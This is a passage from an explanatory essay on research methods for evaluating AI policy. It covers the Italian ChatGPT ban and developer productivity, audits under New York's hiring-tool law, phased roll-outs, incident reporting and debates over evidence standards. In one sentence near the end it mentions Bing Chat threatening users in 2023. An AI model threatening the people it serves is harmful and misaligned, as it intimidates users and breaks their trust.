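Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. Because developers had no time to prepare, studies of the ban avoid the problem of anticipation that complicates studies of the GDPR. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

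Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ChatGPT ban had no significant effect on overall output. On a typical day, 23.1% of users produced something, and the ban changed this by an estimated +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +2.1). This null result is informative because the interval rules out a fall of more than about 4% in the share of active users. Among users with newer accounts, whom they treat as less experienced, activity rose by about 8% and project owners accepted more of their code. One explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty answers that they couldn't recognise.

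However, the standard errors treat the 36,000 users as independent, although the ban affected only one of the four countries. Anything else that made Italians more active that week would look like an effect of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022, and found mostly insignificant effects. They also dropped each comparison country in turn and got similar results.

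The choice of subgroup is harder to defend. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, divided users by whether they listed an organisation and found that those who did were about 50% less likely to release software for two business days. That version therefore emphasised a loss of productivity, while the later one emphasised a gain for beginners, although both describe the same ban. A natural experiment gives researchers a good comparison, but it doesn't stop them from trying several outcomes and subgroups.

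The end of the ban provides a further test, since any effect should fade or reverse once access returns. *Beyond Code* (2025) applies this test by comparing Italian developers with French or Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban.

Neither design measures the effect of having no AI assistants, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available and Italian searches for VPNs, which can get around such blocks, jumped within days. Coding activity also doesn't measure privacy, which was the reason for the ban.

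### Checking compliance directly

Researchers can check whether anyone follows a rule before estimating what it achieves. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual audit for race and gender bias and to notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

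The roughly 95% of employers without an audit may not all have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without an audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many are required to. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

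The published audits probably overrepresent good results. They report an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Employers usually want it to be at least 0.8, and only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that, and some had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it.

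In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The city had no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked demographic data, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 rejected applicants were women who didn't state their sex, including them lowers the ratio to (42/120)/(50/100) = 0.70.

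Compliance checks work better when investigators can observe conduct themselves and know who must comply. *PrivAudit* (2026) tests compliance with California's privacy law by visiting websites under six privacy settings and recording their cookies and tracking scripts. It compares sites subject to the law with sites that are not. The design shows whether websites respond to users' choices, though the two groups of sites may also differ in size or business model. For Local Law 144, the city could make it clearer who must comply by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool.

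### Roll-outs designed by regulators

Regulators can create a comparison group by randomly choosing who must comply first. A city could require 400 employers to audit their hiring tools, and draw lots to decide which 200 must do so this year and which 200 next year. The employers in the two groups would then differ only by chance in size, industry and everything else, and a permutation test can account for those differences. During the first year, the city could compare how often each group rejects equally qualified applicants, if it collects those data from both.

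Financial regulators have more experience with pilots and phased roll-outs. From 2005 to 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed the rules on short sales (bets that a share price will fall) for only some stocks. It also phased in electronic filing for companies between 1993 and 1996.

Published findings from natural experiments are still fragile. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to re-examine 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, including these two. For each paper, the agents varied defensible choices such as the sample, outcome and controls. On average, 68% of the resulting estimates had the same sign as the published result, but only 25% were also significant at the 10% level. In 16% of the papers that reported a positive or negative effect, a single choice decided the result.

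Those percentages may be too pessimistic. For 77 papers, the agents had to replace some of the original data, and a true effect can lose significance when an alternative measure adds noise. Still, results based on a sharp cut-off, such as a size threshold that decides which firms a rule covers, were more robust than difference-in-differences results. The findings closest to the rule's immediate effect also held up better, though that comparison rests on eight papers. An evaluation of hiring audits should therefore look first at whether employers change their tools, and only then at wages or profits. Gao and Xiao's method also makes it practical to test the GDPR studies across hundreds of specifications.

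A lottery can't help much with rules for the most advanced AI models, because few companies build such models. With four developers, there are only six ways to choose which two face a rule first, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/6, or 17%. *Regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, are another option that Brookings recommends. But firms normally apply to join them, and those that apply may be more careful than those that don't.

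### Incident reports with a denominator

As the earlier example of 20 and 60 database entries showed, a rising number of reports can accompany a falling rate of harm. A mandatory scheme can solve this if developers report their number of deployments, or preferably hours of use, along with the incidents:

incident rate = reported incidents / hours of use

Some governments have begun to collect incident reports, which supply the numerator of an incident rate. New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 requires large AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions and found that in February 2025 the EU required reports both on incidents and on how people use deployed systems, while the other six required neither.

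If a reporting duty and a safety rule begin on the same day, nobody can tell whether a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting or worse safety. A government that wants to evaluate the safety rule should start the reporting a year or two earlier and keep the definition of an incident fixed.

Even when every incident is reported, it is hard to tell whether rare events have become less frequent. Suppose incidents fall from 10 one year to 5 the next while use stays the same. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, the second year would have 5 or fewer of the 15 incidents about 15% of the time. For a fall from 40 to 20, the equivalent probability is less than 1%. Regulators can get larger numbers by also collecting near misses, which is useful as long as these have the same causes as the serious accidents.

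### Process tracing with written predictions

Case researchers can write down what they expect to find before they open the files. New York's missing audits would suit this approach, because each explanation for why they are missing predicts that researchers would find different documents.

| Why an employer posted no audit | What a researcher should find if this is true |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No payments to a vendor of such tools |
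| It decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | A legal memo from before the deadline, and recruiters who often overrule the tool |
| It hid an unfavourable audit | An auditor's invoice and an unpublished report with a ratio below 0.8 |

The written list commits the researcher to checking whether recruiters really overrule the tool, when she might otherwise take any legal memo as proof of an honest decision.

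With this design, a researcher can identify why one employer acted as it did and find effects that a count of audits misses. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply. The method requires access to internal records, which a regulator can demand but an academic usually can't. To learn how common each explanation is, the researcher would have to repeat the work for a representative sample of employers.

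### What these designs miss

All of these methods gain precision by narrowing the question. The effects of losing ChatGPT for four days reveal little about the effects of losing it for five years, and a New York hiring law may work differently in Seoul. Comparing exposed and unexposed firms can't show the effect of a harm that reaches both equally, such as a general loss of trust in online information.

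The most serious risks may not appear in the data until it is too late. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had carried a 28% risk of disaster, nine successes would still have happened about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, 1,000 deployments of an AI system without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of about 3 in 1,000 per deployment, which would be intolerable if the catastrophe could kill millions.

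### Acting before strong evidence exists

Bommasani et al. argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks it addresses should meet a high standard. There is a good case for this, because a ban or licensing system is costly and hard to reverse, and early findings about technology rules have often been fragile.

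Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof favours whoever controls the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and the AI industry funds much of the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen signatories had for-profit affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about these affiliations, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

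Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

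The two sides are closer than this suggests, since supporters of evidence-based policy also want more disclosure and better monitoring of harms. They disagree mainly about what governments should do about serious risks in the meantime.

Casper and colleagues are right that waiting doesn't produce evidence by itself. Their claim that the downside of registering models is "practically negligible" is less convincing, because it is an empirical claim and they don't test it. Local Law 144 is a process rule, and after more than a year it had produced 116 audits that can't show whether discrimination rose or fell. A process rule produces useful evidence only if it specifies who must report, what they must count and where the public can find the results.

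How much evidence a government should require depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the government can correct it. A reporting duty that expires after three years needs little evidence, while a permanent ban on a widely used product needs much more, unless the harm it prevents would be irreversible. In that case, no comparison of firms or countries could provide proof in time, so the decision has to rest on other evidence, such as tests of the models. For rules between these two cases, introducing the rule in phases lets a government act while it gathers evidence.

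### A checklist for reading a small-sample study

1. **What does it claim?** A description needs good definitions, while advice to adopt a law needs a counterfactual.
2. **How many separate decisions does it compare?** Count laws and legislatures, not patents, years or EU member states.
3. **When did the rule begin to bind?** Check whether the "after" period includes years before it applied.
4. **Does the outcome contain the explanation?** Look up the components of any index.
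5. **How many analyses could the researcher have run?** Look for a plan written beforehand, or for results under all reasonable choices.
6. **Would one change reverse the result?** Try removing a country, moving a threshold or using another data source.
7. **If it found no effect, what could it have detected?** Multiply the standard error by 2.8.
8. **Does any case resemble the government receiving the advice?** If not, the advice rests on an assumption about a combination that nobody has observed.
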